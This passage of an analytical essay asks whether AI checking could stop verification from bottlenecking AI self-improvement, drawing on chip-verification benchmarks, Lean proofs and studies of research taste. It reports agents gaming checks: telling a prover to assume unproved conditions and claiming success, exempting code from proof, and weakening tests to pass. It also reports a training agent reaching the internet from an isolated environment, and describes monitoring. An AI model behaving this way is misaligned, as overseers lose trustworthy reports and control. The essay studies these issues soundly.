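One engineer's forecast from a few years earlier therefore still holds. TechPowerUp's *AI-Designed Microchips Now Outperform Human-Designed Ones* (June 2021) reported on a Google paper about an AI that arranges the blocks of a chip's layout. In an online discussion of the paper, someone asked whether AI could also automate verification within ten years. The engineer, who had worked on chip layout and processor verification, answered, "Definitely not in the next 10 years." That period ends in mid-2031 at the earliest.

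The respondent expected formal verification to improve only steadily, because the tools were hard to adopt and big chip companies had built their own ways of working over decades. This reasoning has held up less well than the forecast, since most progress since then has come from language models rather than formal tools. The forecast is also vague about what "automated" means. It would fail sooner if the word meant that AI did most of the work than if it meant that companies no longer needed verification engineers.

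### What chip engineers report

The 2026 Siemens survey was the first in its series to report on AI. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the survey's 604 participants used AI or machine learning beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0% of all participants described it as broadly integrated across their verification work.

The leading uses of AI were debugging, writing testbenches and tests, and analysing coverage. Debugging is a good target because it took 47% of verification engineers' time in the 2024 survey. Participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as the benefits, but these are impressions, not measurements of time saved.

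The main barriers were fitting AI into existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results. Cost was not among them. The first is similar to the 2021 respondent's prediction about companies' established ways of working.

The 82.8% figure is a poor guide to how many companies use language models, because the survey's definition of AI included older machine learning and optimization methods. A team that has long used a program to choose which tests to rerun each night could count as an AI user, as could one whose agents write whole testbenches. The 9.0% figure is more informative, but neither figure measures the share of work that AI does, because a company could use AI at every stage and still leave most of the work to engineers.

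### How a verification agent works

A verification agent is a language model that can edit files, run a simulator and read the results. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* describes one that works from the specification through to coverage closure, the point at which the tests meet their coverage targets. An agent of this kind typically goes through these steps:

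1. It reads the specification and lists the behaviours to check. For a queue, these include keeping messages in order and refusing new ones when full.
2. It plans a test for each behaviour: how to get the design into the right state, what inputs to send and when to read the output.
3. It writes the testbench, including a reference model that predicts the right outputs. It may also write assertions, which are rules that a simulator or formal tool can check, such as "every request gets a reply within four clock cycles".
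4. It runs the simulator and reads the log.
5. If an output differs from the prediction, it traces the cause and decides whether the design, the testbench or its own reading of the specification is wrong.
6. It makes or proposes a repair and runs the tests again.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent went through this process while writing a testbench for a queue. By the agent's sixth turn, the testbench could make 15,913 comparisons on a correct version of the queue without a false alarm. The agent then added checks of what happens during a reset, and finished after 15 turns.

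The testbench met its coverage targets and the reference model was correct, but the tests caught only four of the ten bugs planted in copies of the queue. One faulty copy should have captured its input at a single instant, but kept accepting changes for half a clock cycle. The agent changed the input only during the other half, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the bug.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models work best in a loop where simulators and formal tools provide the evidence of correctness. Agents therefore mainly speed up the work engineers do between simulations. The simulator still takes as long as before to run each clock cycle, and an agent that writes wasteful tests can make simulations longer. In one of Qian and colleagues' tasks, an agent wrote a test phase of more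 than 94 million clock cycles, and the simulation timed out.

### How many bugs do agents find?

Qian and colleagues gave agents the same kind of task for 95 designs, which ranged from simple logic to subsystems and from 142 to 22,722 lines of RTL. The agents could read each specification and see the design's inputs and outputs, but not its RTL. They could run their tests on a hidden correct version. The researchers then ran the finished testbench on ten versions with one planted bug each.

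They tried 13 combinations of language model and agent software. The best was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in its Codex software.

| Requirement | Designs on which the best agent met it, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The testbench compiles | 95 |
| No false alarms on the correct design | 90 |
| The reference model is exactly right on new inputs | 67 |
| The tests find all ten planted bugs | 53 |
| At least 90% on each of four coverage measures | 35 |
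| All of these together | 20 (21%) |

The agent found 86% of the planted bugs on average and took about 16 minutes per design. For comparison, 19 experts spent three months building the benchmark, or about 13 working days per design if they worked full-time, although this includes writing the specifications and planting the bugs.

The overall score of 21% probably understates how useful such an agent would be to a company. The agents received no coverage scores while they worked, whereas engineers normally read coverage reports and write tests for whatever is missing. *AgentDV* (2026) automates this process and reports substantially better coverage than a single prompt produces. Coverage was also the requirement the agents failed most often. Without that requirement, the best agent in Qian and colleagues' experiment would have succeeded on somewhere between 20 and 53 designs.

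However, finding 86% of bugs is not enough for a commercial chip. Intel's tests of the Pentium 4 design exposed 5,809 faults, and an agent that found 86% of them would have missed about 800. This is a rough illustration, because planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones, and a second agent might find some that the first missed.

Qian and colleagues also examined 50 failed attempts from an earlier round of testing. In 35, the main problem was that the tests were too weak. One design was a network filter that should accept packets with a particular type code. The agent tried several wrong codes, but none that differed from the right one only in the last bit, so its tests missed a fault involving that bit.

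Another 13 attempts failed mainly because of errors in the reference model. An agent can easily overlook such errors because it writes both the model and the tests. On 26 of the 90 designs where the best agent's testbench raised no false alarms, the researchers' inputs exposed wrong predictions by the model that the agent's own tests had missed.

A longer run does not always produce a correct reference model. An agent using a DeepSeek model spent 253 turns on part of a processor that queues upcoming instructions. It got its tests to pass after removing some of the traffic that had caused mismatches, which weakened the tests without correcting the reference model. The final reference model was still wrong at 1,888 of 24,561 points. With the same DeepSeek model, the agent succeeded on a different design after 113 turns by correcting the reference model and adding harder tests.

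### Assertions, coverage and repairs

Earlier models did much worse at writing assertions. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write assertions from the specifications of 83 designs. They kept only the assertions that a formal tool could prove on the correct design, then tested these on 20 faulty versions of each design.

Up to 95% of the models' output was valid code, but the best model caught only 11.7% of the bugs in a typical run. Many assertions were true but checked too little to expose a fault. Combining the assertions from three runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score from 9.8% to 18.5%.

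In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues also gave the model RTL that contained bugs. This improved the results on some designs but worsened them on some larger ones, where they think the model mistook faulty behaviour for what the designer intended. An AI that checks existing code therefore also needs a good specification, or it may write tests that treat the bugs as correct behaviour.

These scores are not comparable with the 86% in Qian and colleagues' experiment. The benchmarked models were older and could not run a simulator to improve their answers, and assertions are only one part of a testbench. Neither benchmark gives a score for human engineers on the same tasks, so it is unclear how far the AI systems are from human performance.

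Reaching a coverage target is easier to automate, because the simulator reports which situations the tests have missed. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) describes an agent that raised coverage on three small designs from 91.7%, 88.9% and 67.4% to 100%, in at most eight rounds. But coverage shows only that a test reached a situation, not that the design handled the data correctly. Vedantam wrote separate checks for the data but had not yet connected them to the AI's tests, and did not compare the agent with any other method.

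Agents are better at repairing bugs that someone has already found. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 417 bugs that developers had fixed in six open-source chip projects. An agent received the project's code and a description of the bug, and had up to six hours to fix it. The researchers then checked the agent's fix with a test that failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix.

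The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, fixed 70.7% of the bugs. It fixed 97% and 91% of those in two small processor cores. It fixed only 64% in OpenTitan, the largest project, and 62.5% in Rocket Chip, which had the least code, so size was not the only difficulty. The developers' fixes were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the scores too high.

An AI agent's success at repairing ordinary software does not reliably predict its success at repairing chip designs. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) reports that one agent, using an open model, solved 69.6% of the problems on a software benchmark but only 32.3% on a similar hardware benchmark.

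Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI for chip design, have released a harder benchmark. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%. ChipAgents helped create the test and sells products in this market, so the score is weaker evidence than an independent result. The benchmark also covers chip design more broadly, not just verification. Still, the score gives no reason to think that a Fable model, which Qian and colleagues did not test, would have solved most of their tasks.

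### What the vendors say

Companies that sell chip-design software describe much larger gains. In July 2026, Synopsys announced a "fully autonomous" verification workflow that works toward coverage targets and traces the causes of failures (Synopsys, 2026). The company claims its agent can deliver validated RTL up to 50 times faster (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*).

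Synopsys reports a more modest productivity gain for early customers of its AgentEngineer technology, up to twofold, and fivefold in selected cases. The two claims may measure different things, such as the time for one stage and an engineer's overall output. "Up to" also describes the best cases, not the average. Some of these workflows still include people. Synopsys says AgentEngineer has checkpoints for human oversight, and Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer* describes them as configurable.

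Siemens said at a press briefing in August that AI could cut chip design time by up to a factor of ten, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*. The startup Cognichip says its system can cut design times from months to days. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that "our system is self-verified", so designers do not have to check its work themselves. Qian and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about self-verification, because an AI that misreads a specification can make the same mistake in both the design and the tests.

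ChipAgents has several customers. Evertiq's *Rambus, ChipAgents to accelerate chip design with agentic AI* (2026) reports that the chip company Rambus is adopting the ChipAgents platform throughout its business. Design & Reuse's *ChipAgents Helps Andes Technology Dramatically Accelerate Custom Processor Design and Verification* announces a dramatic speedup at another company. These deals suggest customers find the tools useful, but they do not show how much time the tools save. A good measurement would compare similar projects with and without agents, from the start of design to a working chip, but no such results seem to be public.

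Even if the vendors are right, the effect on a whole chip loop would be limited. In the earlier 33-month example, design and checks before tapeout took 12 months. Making both ten times faster would cut the loop to about 22 months. Making them 50 times faster would save only one more month, because manufacturing, tests on the first chips and the respin would take as long as before. At that point, finding more bugs could save another six months by avoiding the respin, far more than finding them faster would.

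### Why has wide use not raised first-silicon success?

Most participants in the 2026 Siemens survey used AI, yet first-silicon success on custom chips fell to 5%. These results could have several explanations other than AI being useless or harmful.

The simplest explanation is that the survey was mostly too early to show the effect of the newest AI agents. Siemens launched its Fuse EDA AI Agent in March 2026 (Siemens, 2026), Synopsys announced its autonomous workflow in July, and Siemens had published the survey's results by early September. Manufacturing the first chips takes about six months, so engineers who could report in the survey whether their chip worked had probably finished most of its verification before these products came out. Some companies had used other agents earlier, however.

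AI may also be helping with faults that are not the main cause of respins. Foster said that faults increasingly arise where parts of a chip interact, and Verification Academy notes that those interactions may not be documented before the first chips arrive. An agent that derives its tests from the specification will probably miss any that it leaves out. Most of the benchmarks test single blocks or the repair of known bugs, so good scores would not show that agents can find faults in these interactions.

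A third possibility is that companies use the time AI saves to attempt more difficult designs. The respondent in the 2021 discussion expected this, and would use a month saved from a twelve-month verification to revise the design or run more simulations. Only a much larger cut, such as from a year to six months, might be worth paying for. More revisions could produce a better chip without making it more likely to work the first time.

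AI may also harm some projects. Engineers might trust weak tests because the tests reach their coverage targets, or AI might produce new RTL faster than a team can check it. The survey can't separate these explanations. It had no questions about AI before 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Companies with the most difficult chips may also be the most likely to adopt AI, which would make its users look less successful even if it helped them.

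Comparing AI users with non-users within the 2026 survey would not help much, because so few projects succeeded. If 82.8% of the 320 custom-chip participants used AI, about 55 did not. If AI had no effect, about three of those 55 would have reported first-silicon success. If AI doubled a project's chance of success, the expected number would be one or two, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

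## When could AI checking remove the bottleneck?

Checking requires labour from engineers and researchers, who write tests and proofs and trace failures; computing for simulations and experiments; physical time in factories and on test benches; and judgement about whether the specification or benchmark is the right one. A more capable AI could nearly eliminate the need for one of these but hardly reduce the need for another, so whether AI checking could remove the bottleneck differs from loop to loop.

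### Labour

The clearest evidence that AI can take over the work of proof comes from mathematics. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Lean's users certified it as correct the day after it was published.

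The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked the proof. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, based on set theory, never to accept a false proof.

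On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein had finished checking it by the next day, and his longest reported run, which used six checkers, took five hours. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide for human readers, still depends on thirteen statements it does not prove. People could therefore rely on the result before anyone had fully explained in ordinary mathematics why it is true.

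Mathematics is the favourable case for AI checking because the statement to be proved is short and mathematicians already agree on it. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody had to write a specification under time pressure.

Even a short statement needs a careful reader, though. The release also proves a generalised hypothesis about where certain related functions equal zero, using its own statements of that hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of these statements need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that lie elsewhere. Without it, they would be false and so impossible to prove, which would have exposed the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may still have a valid proof, and only a reader can notice that it proves less than people wanted.

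#### Proofs about software

AI has also become much better at proofs about software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists eight earlier systems that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. The paper's system gives Claude Opus 4.7 a whole lemma (an intermediate theorem) to prove, with no set method. If the proof checker rejects the attempt, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to thirty times.

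This simple method proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of the standard library of the programming language Rust. A single difficult lemma of this kind can take an expert hours or days.

However, people had already done much of the work. The developers of Iris had stated all the lemmas and arranged them so that later ones could build on earlier ones. Their proofs are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Memorization is less likely to explain another result, in which the system proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from the original Iris to a Lean version.

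Agents do worse when they have to find the lemmas themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code in Lean and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects.

The difficulty grew with the number of steps between a specification and the basic definitions. Across the other runs, agents proved 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more. A project's unproved specifications typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had not found. Invariants also made the seL4 proof so laborious.

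Newer models outperform GPT-5.5, but this problem remains. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 targets (44%) taken from the specifications of 12 real systems, and the choice of invariants again made a large difference.

Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent made its proofs easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code met the same specifications, so this was not cheating. But an AI that did this while trying to speed up its own software would give up the speedup to get the proof.

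#### What the proofs cost

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives some of the few figures on the time and money involved. Philipp supervised AI agents that wrote about 78,000 lines of security software in a language designed for automatic proof. The agents also wrote the annotations that the prover needs, and the prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees.

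For an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of work by a junior developer. That is a 40-fold saving in human time, or about 20-fold after counting the time spent on review and on preparing instructions for the agents. Philipp warns that this is a single comparison. Most of the proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and didn't show that the program computes the right answer.

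If full proofs also took a twentieth of the labour, the eleven person-years of proof specific to seL4 would shrink to about half a person-year. That is a quarter of the time it took to design and write the kernel, whereas the actual proof took five times as long as that work. Labour would then be a minor reason to avoid proofs for similar code.

People would still need to provide some supervision, because agents look for ways around the checker. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some conditions told the prover to assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. Some code, such as network connections, legitimately needs exemptions, so they could not be banned automatically and someone had to look at each one.

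### Computing

If proofs were easy to produce, they would save computing wherever they replaced long test runs, as Intel's proofs did for one part of the Core i7. Checking a proof also takes computing, but little compared with chip simulation. A full proof run of Philipp's software takes hours, about as long as Rubinstein's check of the shorter Riemann proof.

Proofs cannot replace most experiments in machine learning, so any saving there has to come from choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much AI can save this way on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI processor. At least two human experts tried each task under the same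 conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the model with the best of their attempts.

The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Experiments that took an expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. Leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

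The rapid trend applies only to how quickly a model reaches a given score. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled steadily every 14.6 months. If both trends lasted another year, the saving in computing would grow 16-fold and the final scores by a factor of about 1.8. The tasks are also a favourable case, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with quick feedback and easily verified results.

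Choosing experiments better does not shorten an experiment that has to be large. Suppose a generation of AI software takes three months of small experiments and then a three-month training run. Cutting the time for the small experiments by a factor of 2.3 reduces the total from 6 months to 4.3, and even cutting it to zero would leave the three-month training run. All of the experiments in *TasteVal* ran on a single processor, so they do not show how well small experiments can stand in for large ones, which is the question that divided Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

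### Physical time

Faster thinking does not shorten the time a wafer takes to go through a factory. AI could improve the manufacturing process, but engineers would have to check that improvement in a factory too. AI can more easily reduce the number of times a design has to go through the factory.

If each version of a chip has the same chance q of reaching production, regardless of what happened to earlier versions, the expected number of respins is (1 − q)/q. The table assumes each respin takes six months.

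| Chance that a version succeeds | Expected respins | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 14 months |
| 50% | 1 | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.11 | About 3 weeks |
| 99% | 0.01 | About 2 days |

The top row may be too pessimistic, because a second version probably has a better chance than the first once engineers have corrected the known faults. Most of the gain comes before 90%, so a company that reached that level would have little reason to wait for near-perfect checks.

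In the chip loop described earlier, making a trial batch and then enough chips to use would still take twelve months. A perfect simulation of the factory could save up to six of those months by letting a company skip the trial batch and go straight to volume production. It could not save the rest, because the next generation of AI needs real chips to run on.

### Judgement

A faster checker is useful only if it checks the right thing. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu separate judging whether a piece of research is good from deciding what deserves to be evaluated. Better checkers could help with the first problem, but Chen and colleagues argue that they do not solve the second.

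*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to judge research before anyone has done it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for research in AI safety, where results are often hard to measure. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

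Other researchers would pick the same proposal in an estimated 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

Both of those models were among the best on general benchmarks for AI agents, so skill at other tasks does not seem to guarantee good judgement of proposals. But each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to say which models are the better judges.

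The gap between models and people may mean less than it appears to. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and they reached 77% only on the clearest cases. Experts can also be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little computing and could not search the web.

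The models' weakness may also be fairly specific, which might make it easy to train away. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those were among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

AI does better when it can run something and look at the result, as it could in *TasteVal*. It seems to do worse at choosing between its own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and chose among them. There was no evidence that their choice was better than the experiment they had written down first. This is a serious weakness for self-improvement, which makes progress by selecting good changes from many candidates.

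Studies disagree about which part of research judgement AI models are worst at. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026 and found nearly the opposite. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

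Judging AI ideas by whether they match later papers would penalise a good idea that everyone else had missed. But in the blind reviews for *IdeaTaste*, experts gave their lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so those ideas seem more likely to be poor directions than missed opportunities.

A company could avoid much of this problem by giving AI only tasks with a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends this for safety research and points out that people would still decide which scores are worth raising. Choosing scores would take them far less time than checking every change, but they would bear more responsibility for each decision, because a badly chosen score might lead to thousands of automatic experiments.

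### When two checkers share a mistake

An AI checker also has to be reliable, and strong models still fail at some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%.

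These figures probably overstate how often the models fail at easy work, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an AI that reads code and simulation logs needs little visual perception. But even small error rates add up over a long series of decisions.

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If each checker misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% still get through. Testing found 5,809 faults in the Pentium 4. In a design with that many faults, the two checkers would miss about 58 in the first case and 581 in the second.

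Most real cases lie between independent misses and identical ones. If each of two checkers misses a share p of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between the two checkers' misses | Share of faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Adding checkers does not solve the problem if they all miss the same faults. Suppose every copy of a model misreads the specification in the same way, and this misreading causes 5% of all faults. Ten copies would miss that 5% even if they caught every other fault. Ten independent checkers that each missed 10% of faults would together miss only one in ten billion.

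Philipp describes a misreading of this kind. In one module, an agent swapped two items in the formula that produces encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure connections. The code passed the prover because nobody had stated the correct formula as something to prove. The opening exchange with another computer also worked, since it did not depend on the order of those items. The mistake appeared only when the new code failed to exchange the first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used program written by different people.

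Another fault, in FrodoKEM, passed the proofs and the official test cases for the smallest version of the scheme, and only the test cases for larger versions exposed it. In both modules the useful check came from outside the project. The Riemann proof had the same advantage, because its checkers came from several authors. A company that uses one copy of a model to write changes and another to review them loses some of this protection. A rival company's model might restore part of it, though models trained on much of the same text may also share mistakes.

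The table also assumes that faults arise independently of the checker. An AI that trains against a checker may learn to produce the faults that the checker misses, and then more than 10% would get through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one writer's impression of a new model, but it is consistent with the cheating that Philipp and others found in tests with weaker checks.

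### What each loop would need

How reliable a checker must be depends on how much harm a mistake does. A company that can restore yesterday's software in minutes can accept a checker that misses one fault in ten, provided the faults soon become visible, but a chip company cannot. Suppose a chip design starts with 100 serious faults, and checking is equally likely to miss each one, independently of the others. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, the company needs a miss rate of about one in a thousand. Two checkers that each miss about 3% of faults could achieve this if their misses were independent, but not if both missed the same 1% of faults.

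| Change | When checking would stop setting the pace | What would probably set it then |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code | Automatic tests or proofs cover everything the old code did | How many worthwhile gains remain |
| New training methods and architectures | Small experiments reliably predict full-size results, and benchmarks track real usefulness | Computing and the length of training runs |
| New research directions | AI judges proposals at least as well as experts, and does not share the blind spots of the AI that wrote them | Computing and the length of training runs |
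| New chips | About 90% of designs work the first time, including their analog circuits and manufacturing yield | Manufacturing, at about a year per generation |
| New chip factories | New plants produce working chips soon after completion | Construction, which takes years |

The first condition already holds for much routine optimization, such as the kernels that AlphaEvolve sped up. Progress towards the second is hard for outsiders to measure because AI companies rarely publish how often a promising small experiment fails at full size. The condition for chips looks far from being met. Even the steady rate before 2020 was about 30%, and the best verification agent met every requirement on only a fifth of its test designs. The condition could be met sooner if companies changed less of each chip and reused more of what they had already checked.

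Nobody seems to have published a credible forecast of when AI will meet these conditions. The closest is a calculation by Jaffe and Sherburn, who put their estimate of AI's skill at choosing experiments into an existing forecasting model of AI progress, the AI Futures Model. Their estimate moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that choosing experiments better could by itself drive a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%.

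Jaffe and Sherburn call this substitution naive and offer it as an illustration. It assumes that the three-month doubling will continue, although that trend covers less than a year. It also assumes that skill on eight easily checked tasks carries over to research at leading AI companies. And it is a forecast of superintelligence, not of reliable checking, since an AI could become very efficient at raising a score while people still had to find out whether the score meant anything.

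For chips, the only dated prediction is the engineer's 2021 remark that AI would not automate verification within ten years, and the engineer gave no model or data to support it. For judging research proposals, almost every model scored so close to chance on *TASTE* that there is no clear trend to extrapolate. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, but they give no date.

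## Would developers wait for changes to be verified?

Verification slows a self-improvement loop only if developers wait for the results. A company deciding whether to check a change again or start using it can compare what the check would save with what it would cost. Another round of checking is worthwhile as long as

p × d × L > C + D.

Here p is the chance that the change still has a serious fault, and d is the chance that the check would find it. L is the extra loss from finding the fault later instead of now, C is the cost of running the check, and D is the cost of the delay. The left side usually shrinks with each round, because earlier rounds have already caught the easier faults. A company that follows the rule therefore eventually stops checking while some risk remains.

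### A program and a chip

Suppose a company has written a faster version of a program it uses to train AI models. There is a 10% chance of a serious fault, which would waste $100,000 of computing before someone noticed and restored the old version. A day of testing would halve that risk, but it would cost $1,000 in computing, plus the $3,000 that the faster program would have saved that day.

Suppose a chip is ready for tapeout but has an 80% chance of needing a respin. Each month of delay costs the company $20 million. A respin takes six months and adds $30 million in manufacturing costs, so it costs $150 million in total. A month of further checks would halve the risk and cost $23 million, including $20 million for the delay.

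| Round of checking | Program: loss avoided | Program: cost of a day | Chip: loss avoided | Chip: cost of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5,000 | $4,000 | $60 million | $23 million |
| Second | $2,500 | $4,000 | $30 million | $23 million |
| Third | $1,250 | $4,000 | $15 million | $23 million |

The company should test the program for one day and the chip for two months. It would then start using the program with a 5% chance of a fault, and send the chip to be manufactured with a 20% chance of having to revise it and make it again. These figures are all assumptions, but the large difference in testing time comes mainly from how much it costs to undo a mistake.

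A race between companies would probably cut the checks on software long before it cut the checks on chips. If each day without the faster program cost $30,000 instead of $3,000, even one day of testing would cost far more than it saved, and the company would probably settle for an hour or two. With the chip, skipping checks can itself cause delay, because a respin takes six months. The second month of checks halves a 40% chance of a respin, which saves 1.2 months on average, so it is worthwhile however much of a hurry the company is in. The third month halves the remaining 20% chance and saves only 0.6 months, so a company in enough of a hurry would skip it.

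### Ways round full verification

A company can reduce the harm a fault would do instead of the chance of a fault. If it first installs the faster program on 1% of its computers, a fault wastes about $1,000 instead of $100,000, and a full day of testing beforehand is no longer worth the money. This works if the fault shows up quickly and when only a few computers run the program.

AI companies release models in stages for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI later offered GPT-6 Astra to a small group of organisations before its other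 customers.

Stopping a system can be much quicker than finding out what went wrong. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an AI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet connection. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models only after the incident, and kept them paused until 1 October while it investigated and added barriers.

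Making small changes also helps. If a company installs 16 changes together and one of them breaks something, engineers can find it in four tests by ruling out half of the changes that could be responsible each time. If they install the changes one by one, they know immediately which one caused the problem. But a training run or a chip tapeout combines many changes in one expensive step, and small improvements take more test questions to confirm.

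Another option is redundancy, where a second system catches or limits the first one's mistakes. A company can run the old program alongside the new one and compare the results, or have other software watch what a new AI model does. This protects less if both systems tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors. At that rate, if a developer had a fixed stock of computers and monitored all their other work, monitoring would take up about a sixth of their capacity. That would slow a self-improvement loop somewhat, but it would not add a fixed wait to each generation.

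Checks can also continue after tapeout, when they delay nothing because the factory is still making the first chips. In the example above, the design still has a 20% chance of a serious fault at tapeout, so another month of checks has a 10% chance of finding one. If finding it let the company start the respin four months sooner, $3 million of checks would save $8 million on average. The same month of checks was not worth its cost before tapeout. Intel completed some of its Core i7 proofs after tapeout, and the first chips also provide a fast way to test the design.

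#### Faults that nobody has fixed yet

Companies also release products with faults they know about, if the faults seem minor or users can avoid them. Sometimes known faults go unfixed more because of a backlog than a decision. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that AI has found in software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total was marked as fixed.

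A check prevents a loss only if someone acts on the result, so finding flaws faster helps much less when repairs can't keep up. But the ledger is limited evidence about self-improvement, because its counts don't show how serious the remaining flaws are, how recently the maintainers heard about them, or how many have been fixed without being recorded. A company checking its own AI software would also have more control over repairs than one reporting flaws to outsiders, and could have AI write many of the fixes.

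### Faults that later systems inherit

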